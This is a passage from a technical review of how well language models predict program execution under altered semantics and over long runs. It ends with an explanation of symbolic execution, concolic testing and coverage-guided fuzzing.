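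The results also depend on the format of the rules. With swapped operators, QwQ 32B got 71% right in the K format and only 7% in the small-step format, although with new symbols it did slightly better in the small-step format. One possible reason is that the K rules use a separate name for the arithmetic operation, while the small-step rules use the same plus sign for the program's symbol and for ordinary addition, which would make the two easy to confuse. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules (63%, against 41%), so this can't be the whole explanation.

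The researchers computed the correct answers by running the programs under the changed rules. If they had kept the original outputs, models that followed the new rules would have lost marks for it. The paper is less clear about whether the programs themselves changed. It describes them in one place as transformed and in another as keeping exactly the same text while only the rules change. The recomputed answers would be right in either case, but if the text stayed the same, a program with swapped operator meanings does different work from the original, and its run may be shorter or longer. Some of the change in accuracy could then come from a change in difficulty.

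Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to swapped operators had limits. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used longer programs that a language model had translated from C++, and very long programs from a random program generator.

| Programs | Typical length in lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary rules | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Translated from C++ | 106 | 94 | 85 | 91 |
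| Randomly generated | 794 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

The random programs are far bigger than the translated ones, and their branches and loops nest much more deeply. Run length probably doesn't explain why they were so much harder, because a typical run takes about as many steps for the random programs (190) as for the translated ones (180). Gemini 2.5 Pro already made many mistakes on the random programs with ordinary rules. Swapping the operators lowered its score by another 43 points, compared with 3 on the short programs. A model can apparently ignore a symbol's old meaning for a while, but not reliably throughout a large, deeply nested program.

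In another task, the model had to write out the entire run, including every rule it applied and every intermediate state. Most models never got a whole run right, even on the short programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 32% under ordinary small-step rules and 35% under rules that swapped the operators' meanings. Since the swap did not lower its score, confusion with the usual meanings can't explain why the score was low. The task is more likely just very hard, because one misnamed rule makes the whole run wrong.

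### Predicting whether a program will fail

A model that has to predict the final values of all the variables could get them wrong through an ordinary slip in a long calculation. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* uses the same language, the same valid programs (except one that was too long) and the same two kinds of rule change, but the model only has to predict whether the program runs to the end or stops with an error, and to name the rule that an error violates. The task is called PrEx, short for program executability prediction.

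The researchers took 491 working programs and made five broken copies of each. Every copy has a different error: a `break` outside any loop, a `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero, a remainder operation with a divisor of zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. The six outcomes are therefore equally common, and random guessing gets about 17% right.

On the programs written by people, with the rules in the K format, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 99% right with ordinary rules. It got 98% with new symbols, when it had to look up every operator and keyword, but only 77% when a few familiar operators were swapped. At first sight, this is even clearer evidence than PLSemanticsBench offers that old meanings interfere with a model that can otherwise apply the rules.

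The 77% may not show that the model applied the swapped rules, however. Under those rules `*` means division, so a program that divides 3045 by zero should now contain `3045 * 0`. A model that ignored the swap would treat this as multiplication and predict that the program will run. But the swap doesn't directly affect the other four errors. The keywords `break` and `continue` keep their meanings, as does the remainder sign, and an undeclared variable is an error whatever the operators mean. A model that ignored the new rules could therefore be right about five outcomes out of six, or 83% of the time. It might do slightly worse, for example because a valid program that multiplies by zero would now seem to divide by it.

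Seen this way, 77% is roughly what one would expect from a model that ignored the swap. The other strong models scored close to this level, with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B at 81% and Ministral 3 14B at 79%, both using a chain of thought. The paper also reports that accuracy on division by zero in particular dropped under the swapped rules.

Faulty labels could also explain these numbers. The researchers labeled each program by the error they had inserted, and the paper doesn't mention running the altered programs under the altered rules to check the labels. If some of the divisions by zero kept their `/` sign, those programs would multiply under the swapped rules and run without an error. A model that predicted this would be right, but the benchmark would mark it wrong. This would also limit accuracy to about 83%. The PrEx result alone can't show whether the model kept using the old meanings or the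 labels were wrong.

PLSemanticsBench gives better evidence on this point because its reference answers come from running the programs under the changed rules. On that benchmark, a DeepSeek-Qwen 32B model, apparently the same one, fell from 93% to 21% with swapped operators and to 72% with new symbols. Interference from old meanings is still the best explanation for this model, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the harder task.

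Most of the other models in the PrEx study showed the opposite pattern, doing worse on new symbols than on swapped operators. The researchers tested nine models, seven of them both with and without a chain of thought, for a total of sixteen configurations. With the K rules, twelve of the sixteen did worse on new symbols. Across both formats, the median drop was 32 points for new symbols and 19 for swapped operators.

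The task is probably part of the reason. The new symbols replace `break` and `continue`, and two of the five errors depend on recognizing those keywords. The paper reports that accuracy fell most on these two errors under the new symbols. Of the five errors, the operator swap directly affects only division by zero. But when a model has to predict final values, almost every program depends on operators that the swap has changed. The two benchmarks do not contradict each other as much as they seem to, because each change affects a different share of the work.

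Some models also had trouble applying unfamiliar rules, mostly when they had to answer immediately. When it answered directly, Ministral 3 14B got 90% right with ordinary K rules but only 32% with new symbols. A chain of thought raised its accuracy with new symbols to 91%. Looking up a dozen unfamiliar symbols may be too much for a model to do before it has written anything. For swapped operators, a chain of thought raised the same model's accuracy only from 75% to 79%. This small gain is consistent with interference, in which the model applies the usual meaning of `*` instead of looking up the new one, but also with a ceiling near 83%.

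PrEx provides weaker evidence about simulation than PLSemanticsBench does, because its questions often don't require a full run. A model can spot a `break` outside a loop or an undeclared variable just by reading the code. The scoring also penalizes mistakes that have little to do with execution. For one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly explained that the program computes the remainder of a division by zero, but the benchmark counted the answer as a failure because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

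The PrEx study tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models in the PLSemanticsBench results, came out in 2025 and were among the least affected by swapped operators. Newer models may therefore have less difficulty with changed rules, just as reversion on altered Python programs fell between 2023 and 2025.

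## What happens as the run gets longer

A Python interpreter is as reliable on the thousandth pass through a loop as on the first. A model that works through a program by writing out each state can make a mistake at any step, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. If a model works this way, its accuracy should fall as the run gets longer.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer is right only if all n steps are right. The model then succeeds with probability

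P(success) = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,002 steps | Steps until success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

A model that executes each step correctly with probability p = 0.999 would score almost perfectly on five-step programs but fail most runs of 1,002 steps. Failure on a long run is therefore poor evidence that a model was matching patterns on the short ones, since a model that simulated each step with occasional errors would fail too.

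The last column comes from solving the formula for n, which gives ln(0.5) / ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step is barely visible on a short test, but it allows runs ten times as long.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. If a model with p = 0.999 caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective p would be about 0.9999, and it would complete 90% of the 1,002-step runs instead of 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a slightly more detailed model of failure, in which an error first contaminates a run and only later makes it fail. The chance of surviving a long run then depends mainly on how often the language model detects and repairs the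 contamination.

### A model's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that the error rate is constant with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to reply with the new running total, without writing any reasoning first. This is close to line 5 of the toy program. The model only has to look up a number and add it, which requires no planning.

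Of the seven models in this test, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about an even chance of getting through 69. The constant-accuracy formula overestimated how long the models would last because their accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

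Either the conversation's length or the mistakes in it could explain this drop in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even when all the earlier replies were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. One possible reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier mistakes.

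Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers. (If so, the models were presumably adding up the numbers again from the words, which is a different procedure from updating the latest total.)

Asking a model to check itself was less effective. Gemma 3 models made fewer mistakes at first when prompted to verify the previous total, but the checking used up the space for text sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking, and repairs only help if they are more reliable than the original steps.

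Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models managed no more than six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result would require p of about 0.9999. That figure assumes the model added the numbers one at a time, but sums can be regrouped, and the researchers acknowledge that a network could in theory learn to do much of the addition in parallel. They repeated the test with products of small matrices, a task they consider more sequential, and again found that models needed to write out their reasoning.

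### Errors are not evenly spread

The formula can also fail because some steps are much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy for two puzzles and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh conversation. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low at every step. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to swap places, the model made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. An average error rate is misleading here because a model that always gets one particular move wrong will never finish.

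Repeating the question and taking a majority vote did not help on these hard steps, because the model kept making the same mistake. Asking for eight moves at once sometimes helped, apparently because a wrong move soon leads to a visible contradiction. Different models also had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

Dependence between steps can also make the formula too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on software tasks, both separately and in chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate tasks, which predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7%. The paper attributes part of the gap to the grading, which does not check every earlier task in a chain. The rest probably arises because a model that can handle the early tasks in a given setting can usually handle the later ones too. These tasks involve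 using software rather than predicting what it does, but the same could easily be true of programs, since a model that has understood a loop and gets one pass right is more likely to get the next one right.

### The same program with a shorter and a longer input

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* applies the question of length to actual code. It contains 400 cases, each made up of a program and two inputs, one of which takes longer to run. Every case has four tasks:

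- predict the final output on the shorter input
- predict the final output on the longer input
- state the values of certain variables partway through a loop on the longer input
- state the values of the same variables just after that loop ends

The percentages below leave out the few requests that got no response.

| Model and reasoning setting | Shorter input | Longer input | Inside the loop | After the loop |
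|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With high reasoning, every model did worse on longer inputs, and scores fell the most for the weakest. Reasoning affected scores even more than length did, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on all four tasks at its minimal reasoning setting. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8 did no worse on longer inputs than on shorter ones. This may hint that it wasn't stepping through the programs, but its scores were already so low that they had little room to fall.

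The Python cases give 2,397 pairs in which the same model predicted the output of the same program on a shorter and a longer input. The model was right only on the shorter input in 528 pairs and only on the longer one in 147. For the four high-reasoning settings alone, the counts were 339 and 26.

The paper warns against attributing this to run length, because a longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The questions about variables differ from the output questions in answer format, and they also add code to the program. When the researchers compared cases within the same kind of task, they found no clear link between run length and errors. Doubling the length multiplied the odds of an error by 1.05, with a 95% interval of 0.99 to 1.11. Stepping through the program with the same chance of error at each step should have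 produced a much stronger link, unless the programs that ran longer happened to be easier in other ways.

One group of cases was too hard to be very informative. It used a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, on 30 inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning solved 6 of the 120 tasks and none of the 60 about intermediate values. The other six settings solved none of the tasks.

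### A thousand steps in one multiplication

One of the benchmark's cases shows why a correct answer on a long run can be hard to interpret. It comes from a programming contest and has the label abc310_e. The program reads a string S of zeros and ones. Here is its main loop, slightly shortened and with different variable names:

```
a, b, answer = 0, 0, 0
for c in S:
    if c == '0':
        a, b = 1, a + b
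    else:
        a, b = b, a + 1
    answer += b
print(answer)
```

The shorter input is 00110, which takes five passes through the loop and gives 9. The longer input has 1,002 characters and gives 251,502. A model that got each pass right with probability 0.999 would reach that answer about 37% of the time.

But the longer input is just 01 repeated 501 times. Here are the values after each of the first four repetitions:

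| Repetitions of 01 | a | b | answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

The answers are 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5, which suggests that `answer` is k(k + 1) after k repetitions, or 2k characters. The table also suggests that `a` is then 2k − 2 and `b` is 2.

To prove this, suppose it holds after k repetitions and follow the next two characters. The 0 sets `b` to (2k − 2) + 2 = 2k, so `answer` grows by 2k, and `a` becomes 1. The 1 then sets `b` to 1 + 1 = 2, so `answer` grows by 2, and `a` becomes 2k. The new answer is

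k(k + 1) + 2k + 2 = (k + 1)(k + 2)

which is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k, and the values of `a` and `b` fit too. After 501 repetitions the answer is 501 × 502 = 251,502. Someone who spots the pattern needs to follow perhaps eight passes and do one multiplication.

A model could also use this shortcut to answer the questions about intermediate values. The checkpoint inside the loop comes after 501 characters, which is 250 repetitions and one more 0. The formula gives 250 × 251 = 62,750 for the repetitions, and the extra 0 adds 2 × 250 = 500. The total, 63,250, matches the benchmark's answer.

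A correct answer here could come from a formula, as with the loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to 999, so it is weak evidence that a model can keep track of a state for a thousand steps. An irregular string of the same length would be a better test. A record of how much the model wrote would also help, but the benchmark's data don't include token counts.

The benchmark's overall scores also suggest that models don't simply step through programs at a constant error rate. If every error on a five-pass input were a slip during one of the passes, a score of 93% would imply about 98.6% accuracy per pass. At that rate, a model would complete 1,002 passes correctly about once in two million attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 77% of the longer inputs right. This is only a rough illustration, because the other cases have different lengths. Either many errors on short inputs come from misreading the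 program, which has little to do with length, or the models take shortcuts on long inputs. Both are probably true to some extent.

Having a shortcut doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In a small follow-up, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a useful fact, such as a recurrence, about each of 12 difficult programs. Its correct answers rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 in one version of the test and stayed at 24 in the other. In some of its explanations, it stated the fact correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake or miscopied a value.

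### Runs that have no formula

Other researchers have chosen computations that algebra cannot shorten. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) used MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code. Its 64 rounds scramble the data so thoroughly that the only practical way to get the result is to do them all. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to keep track of four large numbers across 196 calls to software tools. In the main test the tools did the arithmetic, so the task was easier than predicting the whole run unaided.

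Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 produced the right one. In those 21, the model must have carried the state correctly to the end, since it could hardly have guessed the result. But another 71 runs ended without a code, including some that the researchers aborted during development.

Pai and Xian take the successes as evidence that long runs are not a fundamental barrier, because 99% accuracy per step would predict only 14% success over 196 steps. They seem right about that, but the result doesn't show that errors fail to compound, since a constant accuracy of about 99.75% per step would also give 21 successes in 34 runs. Seven of the failed runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, which is better evidence against the simple formula because independent errors would not keep occurring in the same place.

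Models did worse when the rules were unfamiliar. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) randomly generated 116 Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The researchers asked for one move at a time, gave the models an exact seven-step procedure for working it out, and stopped at the first mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the four models, ahead of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 moves onward.

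Some failures on long problems don't look like slips at all. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) asked eight frontier models whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. Beyond ten steps of deduction, accuracy fell toward chance, largely because the models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved. This looks more like falling back on a default answer than like losing track of a value. (The study capped most models at 64,000 tokens of output, and a higher limit might have helped.)

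### Which updates newer models can follow

The best evidence on newer models comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its benchmark, StateBench, consists of long lists of assignments to variables, and the model has to give the final values. The assignments come in four kinds:

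| Kind of update | Example | What decides the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | `let x = 4` | The only assignment |
| Overwritten | `x = 2` | The last assignment |
| Changed from its old value | `x = x + 5` | Every update since the variable was last set |
| Swapped | `x, y = y, x` | The whole chain of swaps |

The researchers made all four versions of each list from the same original, with the same number of variables and updates in the same places. Any difference between the versions therefore has to come from the kind of update, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the paired inputs.

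All four models did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, where almost every update mattered, their accuracy fell to chance once the lists reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Length alone cannot explain the drop, because the models handled equally long lists when each new value replaced the old one. In those lists, a model can find the last assignment to each variable and ignore everything before it.

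The failure on lists of additions is more surprising, because that task does have a sound shortcut. A model could add up each variable's increments in any order. Apparently the models could not do even that reliably over thousands of updates.

The researchers also counted the steps in CRUXEval functions at which changing a variable would change the output. The functions formed two clusters, one in which almost every step mattered and one in which hardly any did. In the second cluster, a model can get the right output while being wrong about most of the intermediate states.

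### Real code is hard even when the run is short

Length is also only one source of difficulty. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, RE2-Bench, from earlier tests and popular Python projects. They used nine measures of complexity, none of which is the length of a run, to sort the problems into a simpler and a more complex group. The measures include how deeply loops and conditions nest, how many outside libraries the code calls and how many variables have complicated types. Every problem taken from earlier code-reasoning tests, including CRUXEval, fell into the simpler group.

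The table gives the average percentage correct for ten model settings, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5-mini.

| Task | Simpler code | More complex code |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | 72.3 | 36.1 |
| Input prediction | 65.6 | 28.2 |
| Values that control each loop | 41.1 | 20.2 |
| Which branches the run takes | 71.5 | 22.9 |

Models struggled most with nested loops and conditions, and the problems they got wrong tended to involve longer chains of function calls. Some of the drop comes from the answer format, because real code often returns objects with many fields. Without a template showing which fields to fill in, models averaged only 23.6% when predicting the output of complex code. The template made almost no difference on simpler code.

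Turning on reasoning or increasing it raised scores by only about 5 points on average, far less than in the paired-input benchmark. This is probably because Liu and colleagues told every model to execute the program step by step, so models could write out their work even without built-in reasoning.

One example shows that a failure may have little to do with the length of the run. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out that a loop would run just once, but it started the loop's counter at 1 when the code starts it at 2. It used the wrong value in the rest of its reasoning and predicted that the program would stop with an error. A formula for how errors accumulate does little to explain this mistake, which happened on the loop's only pass.

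## Why reasoning over many paths is harder than following one

In output prediction, the model receives an input, which determines the path. Other questions about a program leave the input open, such as which list makes the toy program return 5, or whether some file could crash an image viewer. Answering them requires considering the paths the program could take on different inputs. Programmers have been building tools for this since the 1970s and have found the problem hard even for software that executes every step correctly.

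### Running a program on unknowns

Suppose the toy program gets a list of three whole numbers, [a, b, c], whose values are unknown. It can still run until it reaches a test that depends on those values. The total starts at 0, and the loop sets x to the first number, a. Line 4 then tests whether a is greater than 1. Both outcomes are possible, so the tool has to follow both.

Symbolic execution reasons over many paths systematically. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes how the tool tracks the next line to run, a symbolic store and a path condition. The *symbolic store* gives the value of each variable as an expression, such as a + c, where an ordinary run would have a number. The *path condition* is the set of constraints the unknowns must meet for the program to have taken this path. An assignment changes the store. At a branch, the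 tool *forks*, which means it makes two copies of all three items and adds the test to one copy's path condition and the test's opposite to the other's.

Here is the path that [3, 1, 2] takes, with unknowns in place of the numbers:

| What happens | total | Path condition |
|---|---|---|
| the total starts at 0 | 0 | none yet |
| fork on a > 1, true side | 0 | a > 1 |
| a goes into the total | a | a > 1 |
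| fork on b > 1, false side | a | a > 1, b ≤ 1 |
| fork on c > 1, true side | a | a > 1, b ≤ 1, c > 1 |
| c goes into the total | a + c | a > 1, b ≤ 1, c > 1 |

Each of the three numbers causes a fork, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths:

| Path condition | Returns | An input that returns 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a > 1, b > 1, c > 1 | a + b + c | none |
| a > 1, b > 1, c ≤ 1 | a + b | [3, 2, 0] |
| a > 1, b ≤ 1, c > 1 | a + c | [3, 1, 2] |
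| a > 1, b ≤ 1, c ≤ 1 | a | [5, 0, 0] |
| a ≤ 1, b > 1, c > 1 | b + c | [0, 3, 2] |
| a ≤ 1, b > 1, c ≤ 1 | b | [0, 5, 0] |
| a ≤ 1, b ≤ 1, c > 1 | c | [0, 0, 5] |
| a ≤ 1, b ≤ 1, c ≤ 1 | 0 | none |

A *constraint solver*, a program that looks for values that meet a set of conditions, fills in the last column. For the third row, it looks for values where a > 1, b ≤ 1, c > 1 and a + c = 5. A programmer can run any solution it finds as a test input. The first row has no solution, because three whole numbers above 1 add up to at least 6.

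If the target is 1 instead of 5, the solver finds no solution in any of the eight rows. This proves that the program never returns 1 for a list of three numbers. Running the program on one list at a time could never prove this, because each row covers infinitely many lists.

Some paths through the code are *infeasible*, meaning that no run can follow them. If a programmer added `if total == 1` just before the return, each of the eight paths would fork again, and the solver would rule out the true side every time. Most tools check for infeasible paths at every fork so they can drop them early.

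### Too many paths, and some that nobody can solve

With a list of thirty numbers, the toy program has 2³⁰ paths, or about 1.07 billion. At one second per path, the solver would take 34 years. An ordinary run on thirty numbers takes at most 93 steps, counted as in the table of the run on [3, 1, 2]. Each additional number adds at most three steps to the run but doubles the number of paths. Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, note that device drivers and programs that read files often check successive parts of the input separately, which multiplies paths in the same way.

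If the length of the list is also unknown, the number of paths has no limit. Lists of up to three numbers give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 paths. Tools usually stop after a fixed number of passes through a loop, so they miss any bug that takes more passes to appear.

A person can often avoid checking each path by noticing something that holds on all of them. For example, the toy program only adds numbers above 1, so its result can't be 1, however long the list is. Tools can sometimes find such facts and use them to summarize a loop, but the early methods could only handle loops that add a fixed amount on each pass and have no branches inside, which excludes the toy program. In 2018 Baldoni and colleagues still listed nested loops as an open research problem.

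Even a single path can be too hard to analyze. Solvers have trouble with multiplication of unknowns and with floating-point numbers. Text is difficult because both its length and its characters may be unknown. Hash functions such as MD5 are harder still, because they are designed to be impractical to reverse. The MD5 hash of a known text is easy to compute, but a path condition may fix the hash and leave the text unknown, so the solver has to work backwards. Programs also call outside code that the tool can't see, so someone has to write a simplified model of what that code does.

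Some path conditions look harmless:

```
if x**3 + y**3 + z**3 == 42:
```

Checking a proposed solution requires calculating three cubes and doing two additions. Nobody knew of a whole-number solution until 2019, when the mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one after more than a million hours of computing time. Each of their three numbers has 17 digits.

No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Python's whole numbers have no size limit, and a programmer can put any such equation in an if-statement. Whether a path is feasible is therefore *undecidable* in general. (If every input has a fixed size, such as 32 bits, a tool could in principle try them all, and the obstacle is only time.)

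### Combining real runs with symbolic ones

*Concolic execution*, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", is the usual compromise. The tool runs the program on an ordinary input and collects the path condition along the way. It then negates one part of that condition, uses the solver to find an input that satisfies the new set of conditions, and runs the program on that input.

From [3, 1, 2], the tool would collect a > 1, b ≤ 1 and c > 1. Reversing the last condition gives c ≤ 1, and the solver might return [3, 1, 0], which follows a new path. *Fuzzing* (Godefroid, 2020) gives a smaller example, a program that fails if x + 3 equals 13. Starting from x = 0, the tool records x + 3 ≠ 13, reverses it and gets x = 10. A random 32-bit value of x would have one chance in 2³² of causing the failure.

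The real run shows that its own path is feasible, so the solver doesn't have to. It can also call outside code directly, although the tool may then miss that code's effects. In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, a function uses outside code to replace x with its absolute value, then reports an error if x is negative. The tool tries x = -1, the outside code turns it into 1, and no error occurs. No input can cause this error, but the tool cannot determine that. Inputs that fail to follow the predicted path can be common, and their survey cites a rate of over 60% from work on SAGE, Microsoft's concolic tool.

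SAGE was still very useful. Godefroid reports that it found about a third of the bugs Microsoft discovered by fuzzing file-reading code during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran it last, so these were bugs that its other methods had missed. In a sample of 130 million constraints from 300 Windows programs, the solver handled about 99% in a second or less, which suggests that the number of paths was a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of individual constraints. SAGE never came close to trying every path, and it still depended on a varied set of starting files.

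### Running a program millions of times

A fuzzer doesn't need to work out any path conditions. The simplest kind changes a few random bytes in a valid file, runs the program on the result and checks whether the program crashes. A *coverage-guided fuzzer* also inserts a little code into the program to record which branches each run takes. If a changed input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it; otherwise it discards the input.

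Fuzzers are bad at finding *magic values*, specific constants that the input must contain. Suppose a program does something interesting only if its four-byte input is exactly "bad!". A random input has one chance in 2³² of matching, so a fuzzer would need about 4.3 billion tries on average, which takes about five days at 10,000 runs a second. Coverage feedback doesn't help, because an input with three correct bytes fails the comparison in the same way as an input with none.

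Coverage feedback does help if the program compares one byte at a time. An input that starts with "b" then passes the first test and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and can look for the "a" next. If the fuzzer always changes the right byte, each byte takes 256 tries on average, or 1,024 for all four. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) analyzes the more realistic case in which the fuzzer picks one of the four bytes at random. Each stage then takes 1,024 tries on average, and the whole search takes about 4,096, or less than half a second. A fuzzer that spent a fixed 65,536 tries on each input it kept would need about 262,000, still far fewer than 4.3 billion.

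In *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), a developer using the name laf-intel announced a way to split the comparisons automatically. Recent versions of the popular fuzzer AFL++ include this technique, according to *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025).

The benefit on real programs varies. In the discussion after the announcement, Konstantin Serebryany described a similar method, which rewards the fuzzer when two compared values become more alike. On code that reads web fonts, the fuzzer's coverage count reached 173 after 1.1 million runs with this method, but was stuck at 24 after 2.1 million runs without it. The method also slowed the fuzzer from 190,000 runs a second to about 5,400. Michal Zalewski, who created the original AFL, saw almost no difference on two image programs during the first several hours. He suspected that the extra feedback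 helped just enough to offset a slowdown of about 15%.

Feedback doesn't help a fuzzer that can't detect partial success. If the program compares a hash of the input with a stored value, correcting one byte of the input changes the whole hash, so the fuzzer gets no signal that the input is closer to a match. In *REDQUEEN*, Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019) name magic numbers and nested checksums as two common problems for fuzzers.

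On real programs, random input changes and a solver give surprisingly similar results. Böhme and colleagues compared AFLFast, their improved version of AFL, with the symbolic execution tool KLEE on the programs from KLEE's original paper. KLEE was faster on six of the nine known errors, but AFLFast found five new bugs that KLEE missed and covered 82% of the code, compared with 78% for KLEE.

In *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* (2024), Wu, Xiang and colleagues tested nine fuzzers on 21 real programs for 24 hours each. Plain AFL covered 4,626 branches on average, and QSYM, which adds a solver, covered 5,067. With a dictionary of constants and keywords taken from each program's code, AFL matched QSYM, covering 5,094. Copying "bad!" from the source code and inserting it in random places is a crude substitute for solving a path condition, but it is often enough. Results varied widely between programs.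 On one that reads photo data, QSYM covered 731 branches and AFL++ without a dictionary covered 159, while on a database program AFL++ covered 6,178 and QSYM 5,013.

### The cost of the next discovery

Adding computers brings diminishing returns in finding new bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. They found that a fuzzer needs twice as many machines to find the same bugs in half the time, but exponentially more machines to find more bugs in the same time. Each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines again.

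Their explanation starts from the chance that n random tries produce at least one input that triggers a given bug:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single try has probability p of triggering a bug, the bug will probably turn up after roughly 1/p tries, so a bug that is half as likely takes twice as long to find. If about as many bugs have a p between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 2,000, and so on down, then each doubling of the number of tries finds only about as many new bugs as the previous doubling did. This would not hold if all bugs were equally likely.

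Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by rescaling the clock, so that six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly, which makes the estimates optimistic. The pattern was also less regular for some programs. In libxml2, a library for reading XML files, discoveries unexpectedly sped up partway through.

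The rule applies only if the fuzzer stays the same. Splitting the check for "bad!" into four comparisons cut the search by a factor of about a million, which no realistic number of extra machines could have done. Several practitioners made a similar point to Böhme and Falk, that improving a fuzzer helps more than running it on more machines.

### Following a run and finding an input

The time it takes to follow one input is proportional to the number of steps in the run. Finding an input is a search, and its cost depends on how much of the program the searcher has to consider. With thirty whole numbers in the list, the toy program gives three very different amounts of work:

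| Question | Work |
|---|---|
| What does it return on this list? | At most 93 steps |
| Which list makes it return 5? | One well-chosen path, such as a 5 followed by 29 zeros |
| Does any list make it return 1? | 1.07 billion paths, or one fact that holds on all of them |

Finding an input isn't always hard, since a single suitable path is enough. This may partly explain why GPT-4's direct answers on CRUXEval were about as accurate for inputs as for outputs. Showing that no input exists is harder, because the argument has to cover every path.

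Fuzzers do well just by executing programs, and solvers do well by reasoning about them without a concrete run. A language model that could only simulate execution would have to work like a fuzzer, which would be far too slow. At just 20 tokens per run, it would need about 82,000 tokens for the 4,096 tries at "bad!" and 86 billion for the 2³² tries.

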